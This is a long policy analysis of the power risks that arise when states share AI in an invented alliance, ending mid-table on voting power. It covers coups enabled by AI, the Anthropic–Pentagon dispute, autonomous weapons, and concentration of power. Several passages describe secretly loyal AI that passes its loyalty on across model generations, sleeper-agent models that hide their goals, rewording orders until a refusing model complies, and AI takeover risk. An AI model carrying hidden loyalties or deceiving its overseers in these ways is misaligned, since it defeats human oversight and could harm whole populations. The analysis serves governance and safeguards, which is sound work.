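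*J should be able to refuse AI mediation without penalty.* The United Nations' 2012 guidance lists consent among the fundamentals of mediation, according to *What's so Bad about Bias?*. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was to facilitate it, especially if they already distrusted AI. The alliance should therefore offer a human mediator on the same terms, and let J switch at any point without losing services, votes or its place in the queue for new services. J's officials can check whether any member has ever refused A's mediator, and what happened to that member afterwards. If none has, they should find out why.

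## Checking who commands policing and armed force

In the invented alliance, a public-safety system on A's computers directs the police of all ten states. J can leave the talks if it distrusts A's mediator, but its citizens can't opt out of the police. J's officials should find out whose orders the system follows, and how many people would have to cooperate before it carried out an unlawful order.

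### Why rulers have needed many people

A ruler who wants to arrest his opponents needs people to watch them, decide whom to arrest and make the arrests. Listening to 10,000 people around the clock, with one officer assigned to each person at all times, would take 42,000 officers working 40 hours a week, and any of them might warn a target or talk to a journalist. Software that transcribes the calls and flags suspicious ones might need only a few dozen staff. AI can also draw up the list of targets, and drones can patrol a district in place of officers who might have relatives among the protesters.

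Replacing military or police units with AI can make an unlawful order more likely to be carried out, even if the remaining commanders are no more obedient than before, because fewer people can refuse. Suppose an order needs 20 commanders, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI replaces most of their units and the order needs only 3 commanders, the chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73%.

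This assumes the commanders decide independently, which they rarely do. They hear the same rumours and watch what the others are doing. Suppose the order looks likely to succeed half the time, and each commander then obeys with probability 0.98. The other half of the time it looks doomed, and the probability is 0.82. The average is still 0.9, but all 20 now obey 34% of the time. In the extreme case where everyone copies the first commander, the number of commanders makes no difference.

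| How the commanders decide (invented figures) | All 20 obey | All 3 obey |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12% | 73% |
| Influenced by whether the order looks likely to succeed | 34% | 75% |
| By copying the first commander | 90% | 90% |

The ruler may not need every commander to obey. If any 18 of the 20 independent commanders are enough, the chance of success is 68%, and if any 15 are enough, it is 99%. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) reports that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. The people who matter most are therefore those the ruler cannot bypass, such as the only officer who can release the weapons.

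Machines that run the same model should count as one commander, because they will probably all respond to an order in the same way. If the model refuses an order, the person giving it can reword it and try again. If the model refuses nine attempts out of ten, and the attempts are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds. A general who received 20 versions of the same unlawful order would probably have alerted someone by then. But AI could be stricter than people, since developers can train it to refuse unlawful orders from anyone, and it has no career or family to threaten.

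### The argument of "AI-Enabled Coups"

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Current systems are far less capable, but many researchers and industry leaders think it plausible that AI will surpass human experts within five or ten years.

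One danger is AI loyal to a leader. The report does not assume that such AI will be built by default, because officials, lawyers and the public will press for systems that follow the law. But competition between states could lead to rushed decisions. In one scenario, a military buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. Even without robot soldiers, a president could do a lot of damage by replacing civil servants with loyal AI and using it for surveillance, censorship and action against opponents. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even the people who helped carry it out.

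AI might also have a hidden loyalty. A company's chief executive could order an AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, until some of them had passed every security test and were running military systems. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. That supports the basic idea, but it doesn't show that a loyalty could survive several generations of models and a military's inspections.

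Finally, a few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves. They could use it to design weapons without involving employees who might report them, or to hack into the state's robots. They could also use it to plan propaganda, look for gaps in the constitution, and build loyal systems that nobody else could detect. Davidson and his co-authors expect such people to justify exclusive access on grounds of security or productivity. Anthropic cited security when it released Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners in April 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026). Sharing a model with 50 partners is very different from giving one ruler sole access, and the reason was sensible given the model's skill at finding software flaws. But a government could also cite security to limit access to far fewer people.

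Of these dangers, openly loyal AI deserves the most attention now, because a government can create it just by writing the specification in its own favour, without secrecy or a large technical lead. The argument that AI could enable a full military coup is more speculative, since it depends on robots that nobody can yet build and on how far ahead the plotters' AI is. If parliament, the courts and rival companies have AI that is about as good, they can use it to expose or resist a coup. The report accepts that the risk is much higher with a single leading project. It recommends that militaries buy AI from several providers, and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

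### When the system belongs to an alliance

An alliance brings in officials who owe the leader nothing. Suppose an unlawful order by A's president needs 3 commanders in A, who would each obey with a probability of 0.9. Suppose it also needs approval from 3 officials in other member states, who would each agree with a probability of 0.5. Requiring the foreign approvals lowers the chance that everyone goes along from 73% to 9%. Adding three more commanders from A instead would lower it only to 53%. The foreign approvals would also block some lawful orders. If each foreign official is unreachable or wrongly refuses 5% of the time, 14% of lawful orders will fail, and people could die as a result in an emergency. The approvals also protect people only if the system cannot act without them. If A's engineers can send it commands directly, the chance is still 73%, even if the treaty requires foreign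 approval.

Voters in any one state have less control over a shared system than over their own police. J's voters can remove a minister who misuses a national force. But J has 5 of the alliance's 100 votes, so a new government that promised to change the system's rules would need 50 votes from other members. J's ministers could also blame the alliance for decisions they privately supported.

The host could use the system to interfere in another member's politics without sending any troops. During a riot outside J's parliament, for example, A's operators could have the system send the nearest police crews to the other side of the city. They could also follow an opposition leader through J's cameras. J's own president could also ask A to break up a peaceful protest with drones if J's police refused to do it. The drone operators would never have to face the crowd.

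A hidden loyalty in a shared model would affect the police of ten states at once. But the other nine governments would have good reason to look for a loyalty to A. In a purely national system, the government that should look for a hidden loyalty might be the one that ordered it. The alliance could reduce exclusive access by giving all members new models at the same time. But if only A's security services got the strongest version, the other members would have helped pay for A's lead over them.

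### Evidence from surveillance

The best evidence that AI already helps a government control its people comes from facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combines data on AI companies and government contracts with reports of unrest across China since the early 2010s. It finds that local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest. It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, since authorities may buy most where they expect the most trouble. The study therefore uses the weather, which affects whether people protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. The companies that won the contracts also developed more new products, for both government and commercial customers, and became more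 likely to export.

This research covers a past period and a system in which police officers still made the arrests. It also relies on reports of unrest, so a drop in reports could partly reflect better censorship. Still, it provides evidence that surveillance technology can reduce open opposition, which many people had only assumed.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It found no such pattern in their imports of AI from the United States. The imports from China coincided with a decline in the quality of institutions, but this does not show that the technology caused the decline, because a government that is becoming more authoritarian may both weaken the courts and buy cameras. This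 trade matters for an alliance because a supplier can strengthen a foreign government against its people without commanding any of its police.

Facial recognition can find a known person in a crowd. Language models can read what millions of people write and pick out those who might cause trouble, which used to require too many analysts to be practical. This possibility was part of why Anthropic fell out with its largest military customer.

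### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Defense Department permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

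On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

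The department designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She struck down one designation and the ban on business with contractors. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he called it a risk.

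On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that they were irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

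The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, though other agencies may use it. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

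The government is right that a private supplier should not be able to veto military operations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the department makes military decisions. The department is also free to choose another supplier, as Lin acknowledged in the ruling. The government's fear of sabotage is less convincing, because Anthropic had no access to its models once the department had deployed them. It could not technically enforce its terms or directly see how the department used Claude. But it could still have built restrictions into a later version, which was Katsas's concern.

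The dispute suggests that a supplier's refusal is a weak check on a determined government. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. OpenAI made its own deal, with limits on mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Asked what it would do if the government broke the terms, OpenAI said it could end the contract, an answer that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports with some disbelief. Ending the contract would not undo past surveillance, and OpenAI would first have to discover the breach.

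Other suppliers may now be less willing to refuse. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials warn that any safeguard the department dislikes could lead to a designation. The officials are supporting one side in a lawsuit, but the appeals court's reasoning makes their concern plausible.

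Laws would be a firmer limit than contracts. Senator Elissa Slotkin blamed the dispute on Congress for not setting clear limits on AI in lethal weapons, according to Axios's *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). The main American rule is a Defense Department directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a commander can still assess the situation, activate a weapon and let it choose its own targets, without anyone having to approve each attack. The department can change the directive itself but must notify Congress within 30 days. As of April 2026, the department was not publicly known to use any frontier model in autonomous weapons.

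For people in other countries, whom the restrictions cover matters as much as how strict they are. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI's limit covers domestic surveillance. Neither restriction would protect J's citizens if A were the United States. An alliance that wants to protect them has to write restrictions into its own contracts that cover the residents of every member state.

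### OpenAI's partnership with NATO

The NATO military alliance now uses frontier AI from a company in one of its member states. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity platform. OpenAI's partner is NATO's communications and information agency. The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity* lists uses including reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity and testing fixes for security flaws. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, OpenAI put NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month. OpenAI also supported a NATO-affiliated exercise in which participants built AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight.

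The announced work is limited to cyber defence, so it does not put an American company in command of anyone's troops. But an attacker could use a list of unrepaired flaws in allied networks, so members should know who at OpenAI and in the US government can see what the tools find. They also need a plan for an order like the one on Fable 5, which cut off foreign users within hours. The agency's director, Dylan Browne, said that data on its use of AI would help it evaluate competing products. That suggests NATO has not committed to a single supplier, but almost everything known about the arrangement comes from OpenAI's announcement.

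### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The law of war already applies to such weapons, so armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that governments have discussed specific rules for more than a decade without agreeing whether to make them binding.

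The latest conference on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Willing states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, but their treaty would not bind countries that did not join.

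Even a binding protocol might not cover the alliance's police drones. The convention applies to armed conflict and excludes riots and similar disturbances, so negotiators would have to extend the new rules to policing. Ten states buying a system together have an easier task than the convention's 128 parties, because they can refuse to pay for one that attacks people without a human decision.

### Tests for a public-safety system

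J's officials can start by listing what the system can do in J and who controls each action. The table does this for three orders in the invented alliance.

| Order | Who can give it | Who could refuse | Can J stop it? | Data that leaves J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a police crew somewhere | J's control room; operators in A | The crew; J's dispatchers | Yes, by radio | Emergency calls; crews' locations |
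| Follow a person by camera | J's police; operators in A | Staff in A, if they see the order | Only by switching off the cameras | Faces and movements |
| Move a patrol drone | J's control room; operators in A | Nobody once the order is sent | Only with a separate radio link | Video |

*Who can give an order?* The list should include maintenance and emergency accounts and anyone who can change the software, since one update can have the same effect as thousands of orders. J should then take the most dangerous order that anyone on the list could give and count the people who would have to take part. If two technicians in A could carry it out, rules that require a minister's signature offer little protection.

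*Who can refuse?* A person can refuse an unlawful order only if they know about it, have enough information to see that it is unlawful and have time to stop it. An officer told to go to a certain street may not realise that the system is emptying the area around parliament. A supervisor overseeing 200 drones that each need approval once an hour has only 18 seconds for each decision. J should also check whether anyone has refused an order before and what happened to them.

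*Can local command override the alliance?* J's police should be able to ground every drone in the country and direct their own crews with A's connection switched off. They need to practise this, as grid engineers do in a cut-off drill. But if J's government alone controls the drones, the alliance cannot stop it from using them against its own people. One solution is to require approval from both J and the alliance before a machine uses force, and let either one stop it. A could misuse its right to stop the machines during a coup in J, so J needs enough human officers to protect its parliament without the machines.

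*What data crosses the border?* A public-safety system could collect faces, phone locations, criminal records and the names of informants. A's government could use these to find a minister's secrets or identify the organisers of a protest against A. Storing the data in J protects it only partly, because A may be able to order its companies to hand over data they hold abroad. American law has allowed this since 2018. J could keep the raw footage on computers run by its own agency and send the alliance only the alerts that another member needs. J's officials should also ask how long A may keep what it receives, since a future government in A could use the records for other purposes.

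## Comparing an alliance with the alternatives

Even if J's officials find that the invented alliance fails several of these tests, they should not reject it for that reason alone. They need to compare the alliance with what would probably exist without it. If J stays out, A's companies may sell the same AI without any common rules, or two blocs may compete over it.

Power is still fairly dispersed. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Advanced AI could develop under at least six arrangements. One state could lead all the others, several rival states could each build frontier models, or a few companies could dominate with little government control. The other three are the forms of alliance: a supply coalition, a joint project and a universal control authority.

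### What to compare

An arrangement is safer if many people have to agree before anyone can abuse its power. In the past, relying on very few people was a handicap for rulers. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that dictators usually choose loyal officials over able ones, because the general who wins wars is also the one best placed to mount a coup, and that their states govern badly as a result. AI could help a dictator watch able officials more closely or do without them, so relying on very few people might become less of a handicap.

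Competition can push AI developers to rush out new models even when they would all be better off testing them thoroughly. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both test and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each developer gains 1 more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and end up with 2 instead of 3. Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, uses this game, the prisoner's dilemma, to explain why companies may not hold back on their own, and adds that China could surge ahead if only the United States showed restraint. A fine of 3 for rushing would make testing the better choice if the developers expected a more than one in three chance of being caught.

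Someone must also be able to stop a dangerous system and keep it stopped. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) summarises an argument by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He sees a good chance that very powerful systems would leak or be stolen if their developers delayed deployment for safety reasons. A pause by one developer may therefore only hand the system to somebody less careful.

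Finally, some mistakes are permanent, so nobody could learn from them and try again. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish recoverable catastrophes from irrecoverable ones, such as a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence permanently even if nobody seized power. Companies and governments that kept humans in charge would lose out to competitors that did not, until people no longer had the economic or political power to reverse the change.

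### The six arrangements

| Arrangement | Who must agree before power is abused | Pressure to race | Stopping a dangerous system | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading state | Few people: its leader and those who run its AI | Low once its lead is secure, high before | Easy for that state, very hard for others | Hard, unless its own citizens can replace the government |
| Rival states | Few in each state, but the other states can resist | High, because each fears falling behind | Each state can stop only its own | Often possible, because others may have chosen differently; a war could be permanent |
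| A few companies | A few executives, if their government does not step in | High, because customers can switch to a better model | Their government can order it within hours | Possible while governments remain stronger than the companies |
| Supply coalition | Few in the state that runs the models; other members can withhold supplies | High towards outsiders, and some between members | Quick for the host; slow for members that control only supplies | Fairly easy, because members keep their own laws and systems |
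| Joint project | Few if one state holds the weights, more if members share control | Low between members, high towards outsiders | Easy for whoever controls the data centres | Hard, because members have given up separate projects |
| Universal authority | Only those inside it, because no outside power remains | Low, if it can find secret projects | Possible everywhere | Hardest, because nobody outside could correct it |

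The arrangements that best reduce racing also make mistakes hardest to undo. Design matters most for the joint project, whose members could share control of the weights or leave everything to the host. A supply coalition may share power less widely than it appears to. If only one member can build frontier models, as is nearly the case in Pax Silica, the coalition resembles a single leading state with suppliers.

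Rival states are the hardest alternative to assess. Basu notes that the only wartime use of atomic bombs came while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, and that restraint followed once the Soviet Union and others had the bomb. This supports a balance of power, although the evidence comes from one technology and the bombing happened during a world war. Restraint also depended on having time to think. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, believed that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the crisis would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times as fast. If AI speeds up weapons development, leaders may have to make similar decisions with much less time.

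Companies currently provide some of the balance. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* described two firms, Anthropic and OpenAI, pulling away from the rest in early 2026. It suggests their lead could grow partly because of cybersecurity, since if attackers use the best model, defenders have to buy one at least as good. That also strengthens the pressure to race. The two companies' rivalry gives J a choice of supplier, but both are American and therefore subject to the same government.

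### The case for central control

In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It would be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the most important things that happen in its territory. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. Its main attraction is that it could end arms races, but it could also solve problems that each state now leaves to the others.

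Bostrom gives a more urgent reason in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made them easily from ordinary materials. If only one person in ten million wanted to use such a weapon, that would still be 800 people in a world of eight billion.

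No government today could reliably stop all 800. Bostrom argues that a civilisation facing such a technology would need much stronger preventive policing, and that some other black balls, such as weapons that reward the state that strikes first, would require effective global governance. He offers this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that the same powers could help a tyrant. If he is right, his argument supports an authority over every state, because an alliance of ten states could not stop someone from building the weapon in an eleventh.

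In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a less sweeping plan, led by a coalition of democracies. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since autocrats can use it for propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wanted the coalition to secure the supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped its remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

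The proposal treats autocratic power as a serious threat but doesn't say how the democracies would control one another. Amodei addressed this problem later, in a CBS interview in September 2026. He worried that one government could abuse the technology "just as easily as a single company could", and suggested that a combination of elected governments might oversee or jointly govern it, though he expected this to take years. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* replies that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all, and that nobody voted for it. That is a fair objection to the company's claim to democratic legitimacy. A government might answer it by putting the question to its voters, but a "no" vote in one country would not stop developers elsewhere.

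### The case against it

The more a central body controls, the more someone gains by capturing it. Bostrom concedes that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. Supporters can reply that capture would be hard if the body needed approval from people in several countries. In the earlier example of an unlawful order, adding three foreign officials reduced the chance of everyone complying from 73% to 9%. But a president who controlled the weights could bypass those officials without capturing the council.

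A well-intentioned central body could also make a permanent mistake. *by strong default asi will end liberal democracy* argues that even locking in liberal democracy would be an error, because it would prevent people from adopting a better form of government that nobody has thought of yet. *the value of moral diversity* adds that if one country came to dominate the world, fewer value systems would shape the future and people would have less opportunity to trade across moral differences, though it recognises that this diversity also has costs.

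Supporters of central control can answer that competition also causes permanent mistakes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, rivals could gradually replace people without any government choosing that result, and only a body with authority over all the rivals might be able to stop it. This is the best argument for giving an international body at least the power to stop things, but a much weaker argument for letting it run them.

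The objection about exclusion applies most directly to Amodei's plan. A state that expects the coalition to gain a lasting military advantage has a reason to act first, for example by speeding up its own work, stealing the coalition's model weights or attacking a data centre. Amodei would reply that rivals are racing anyway and that the offer of benefits gives them a way to join. The offer may persuade small countries, but a large rival would have to trust the coalition to keep sharing once it had the advantage.

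Countries without frontier companies have little reason for such trust now. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes governments of the Global South as watching from the sidelines when President Trump and AI executives signed their accord on 29 September. The accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. States that had no part in making these rules and can't inspect what the companies do may well prefer to support a rival supplier.

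### A proposal for four institutions

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out four institutions that would build on one another:

- National regulators would require developers to give notice of very large training runs, protect the weights, report how they use their data centres and share safety tests. Regulators might later have to approve each run and release.
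- An International AI Agency would help states align these rules and check that they follow them. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would also promote access to the technology.
- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only states whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.
- The United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training runs together in a public-private partnership.

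Access to chips would be the incentive at every stage. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each controlled good in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Having so few suppliers would make cheating easier to detect. An auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would not learn what the chip was computing.

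The scheme depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge amounts of computing power in a few places. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced that need or developers could spread training over many sites. He also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. Christiano thinks AI could far surpass people at almost everything within a year. If he is roughly right, most of the scheme would come too late.

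Belfield considers an allied project more legitimate, secure and peaceful than one run by a single state or a large company, but he concedes that it would cut the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose each project has a 5% chance that someone captures it and, separately, a 2% chance of a serious accident. Suppose also that whoever captures a project goes on to take control 80% of the time if it is the only one, but 10% of the time if three rivals can resist.

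| Invented chances | One project | Four projects |
|---|---|---|
| Someone captures at least one project | 5% | 19% |
| Someone captures a project and takes control | 4% | 2% |
| At least one project has a serious accident | 2% | 8% |

With these figures, a single project cuts the chance of an accident from 8% to 2% but doubles the chance of a takeover by people. The takeover result depends on how well rivals can resist. If a captured project succeeded in taking over 20% of the time despite three rivals, the chance of a takeover would be about the same under both options. Four projects might also have more accidents than the table shows, because they would be racing one another.

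Governments could adopt some of the four institutions without the others. They could keep several projects and use the national rules, the agency and the chip agreement to make each one safer. If inspections cut each project's accident risk from 2% to 1%, the total for four projects would fall from 8% to 4%, and there would still be rivals that could resist a takeover. The chip agreement would still concentrate some power, because whoever certified a state's rules would decide whether that state could import chips.

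### Letting several parties stop dangerous work

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would address the problem of a captured centre differently, by letting both a central body and individual states halt dangerous AI work. A president who controlled the central body could not stop other states from halting a dangerous project, and states could still act if the central body were deadlocked.

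The drawback is that more parties can also stop harmless work. Suppose the ten-state alliance adopted the strategy. Its central body has a 70% chance of recognising and stopping a dangerous project, and each state has a 30% chance. Each of the eleven also has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless one. If they judge independently, the results depend heavily on whether one objection is enough:

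| Rule (invented figures) | Dangerous projects stopped | Harmless projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Central body alone decides | 70% | 5% |
| Any one of the eleven can stop a project | 99% | 43% |
| Any two of the eleven can stop a project | 94% | 10% |

Requiring two objections keeps most of the protection and avoids most of the false alarms. But the states would rarely be fully independent. They could all miss the same danger if they relied on the same tests, and allies might object together for political reasons. The members would therefore need more than one source of evidence.

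A right to stop work is also worth little to a state that cannot enforce it. If J objected and A ignored the objection, A's data centres would keep running unless the equipment itself needed J's approval to continue. Without that requirement, J would have to threaten A with sanctions, sabotage or force. A could make such threats far more credibly than J could, so a strategy meant to protect all states might protect mainly the strong ones.

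The right should also apply only to training and releasing new systems. If any member state could halt an AI service already in use, it could cut off its neighbours' electricity dispatch, which only A can do now.

### Estimates of extreme concentration

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century. It also assumes that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what those in control of them intend.

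More than half of this risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are:

- an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI;
- a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company.

Routes involving a company leader add up to only about 8%. The main reason nonplus gives is that the company's own government would notice its growing power and could step in.

The two assumptions matter a lot. For a reader who gives superintelligence this century a 70% chance, and a solution to alignment a 50% chance if it arrives, the 23% falls to about 8% (0.23 × 0.7 × 0.5). The lower figure does not make the future safer overall, because AI systems might take control if alignment fails. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) puts the risk of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can.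 The 8% also leaves out any concentration of power that happens without superintelligence.

Very little evidence supports the 23%. nonplus gives wide ranges and explains that they combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can keep a forecaster's opinions consistent, but it can't make the inputs more reliable. If a route to power needs four steps and each has a 50% chance of succeeding, the route has a 6% chance. At 65% per step the route's chance is 18%, and at 35% it is 1.5%. Two reasonable people who differ moderately about each step could differ twelvefold about the route.

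Other estimates add little certainty. *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a probability of over 50% that the world is heading for stable autocracy by default, and uses a simulation to argue that the time to prevent it runs out around 2027. Its author expects to be wrong in specific ways. The two estimates also measure different things, since an autocracy run by a thousand officials would count toward one and not the other. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining the pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind seemingly precise figures. Its authors claim no special knowledge of AI, but this is good advice for anyone using nonplus's work, because the routes and the obstacles to them are more useful to a negotiator than the total.

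Designing an alliance to reduce the risk from one of the two largest routes could increase the risk from the other. An alliance of democracies could make it harder for an autocracy to overtake them, which supports Amodei's plan. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool for authoritarians, so this danger may be smaller than it seems. But an alliance that gave its host's president and leading company all the best AI would make their partnership more dangerous. If the two routes were equally likely to begin with, halving the first risk and doubling the second would raise their combined risk by a quarter.

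nonplus expects governments to restrain companies, and a company's staff and owners might also restrain a president. Both checks are weaker in a public-private project, where the government and the company are partners. Members should therefore insist that a body outside the partnership can see what it is doing and stop it.

They could also spread out physical control of AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across those countries. In the invented alliance, B and C could host enough of the computing power that A's president and companies could not run the largest systems alone. The democracies together would keep their lead over an autocratic rival, but A would need its partners' cooperation to use that lead.

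## Setting votes, vetoes and the right to leave

If B and C ran some of the invented alliance's data centres, A's government would need their cooperation and would have more reason to respect a council vote. The members would then have to decide how many votes each state gets, how many votes a decision needs and on what terms a state may leave. They should not judge the deal by the vote totals alone, because a state's share of the votes can differ greatly from its influence on results.

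### Counting power instead of votes

Suppose state X has 50 votes, Y has 49 and Z has 1, and a decision needs 51. X can pass a proposal with either of the others. Y and Z cannot pass anything without X, because they have only 50 votes between them. Y is therefore no more useful as a partner than Z, despite its 48 extra votes.

The Banzhaf index measures this kind of power. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used it in 1965 to show that the votes of some members of a county board in New York State could never change a result. The first step in calculating it is to list every combination of states whose yes votes would pass a proposal. The next is to mark the states in each combination whose vote is critical, meaning that the proposal would fail if that state alone switched to no.

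| States voting yes | Votes | Critical states |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 99 | X, Y |
| X and Z | 51 | X, Z |
| X, Y and Z | 100 | X |

X is critical three times, Y once and Z once. Each state's index is its share of the five cases, so X has 60% of the power, and Y and Z have 20% each.

The same method works for the ten-state council, where A has 40 of the 100 votes. A decision needs more than 50 votes, which means at least 55 because each state's votes are a multiple of five. A is critical when the other states voting yes hold between 15 and 50 votes. If they hold fewer than 15, the proposal fails even with A's support, and if they hold 55 or more, it passes without A. The other nine states can split between yes and no in 512 ways. Their yes votes total 10 or fewer in 30 of these and at least 55 in 8, so A is critical in the remaining 474.

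| Invented state | Votes | Times critical, more than 50 needed | Share of power | Times critical, 65 needed | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 474 | 67.5% | 376 | 45.5% |
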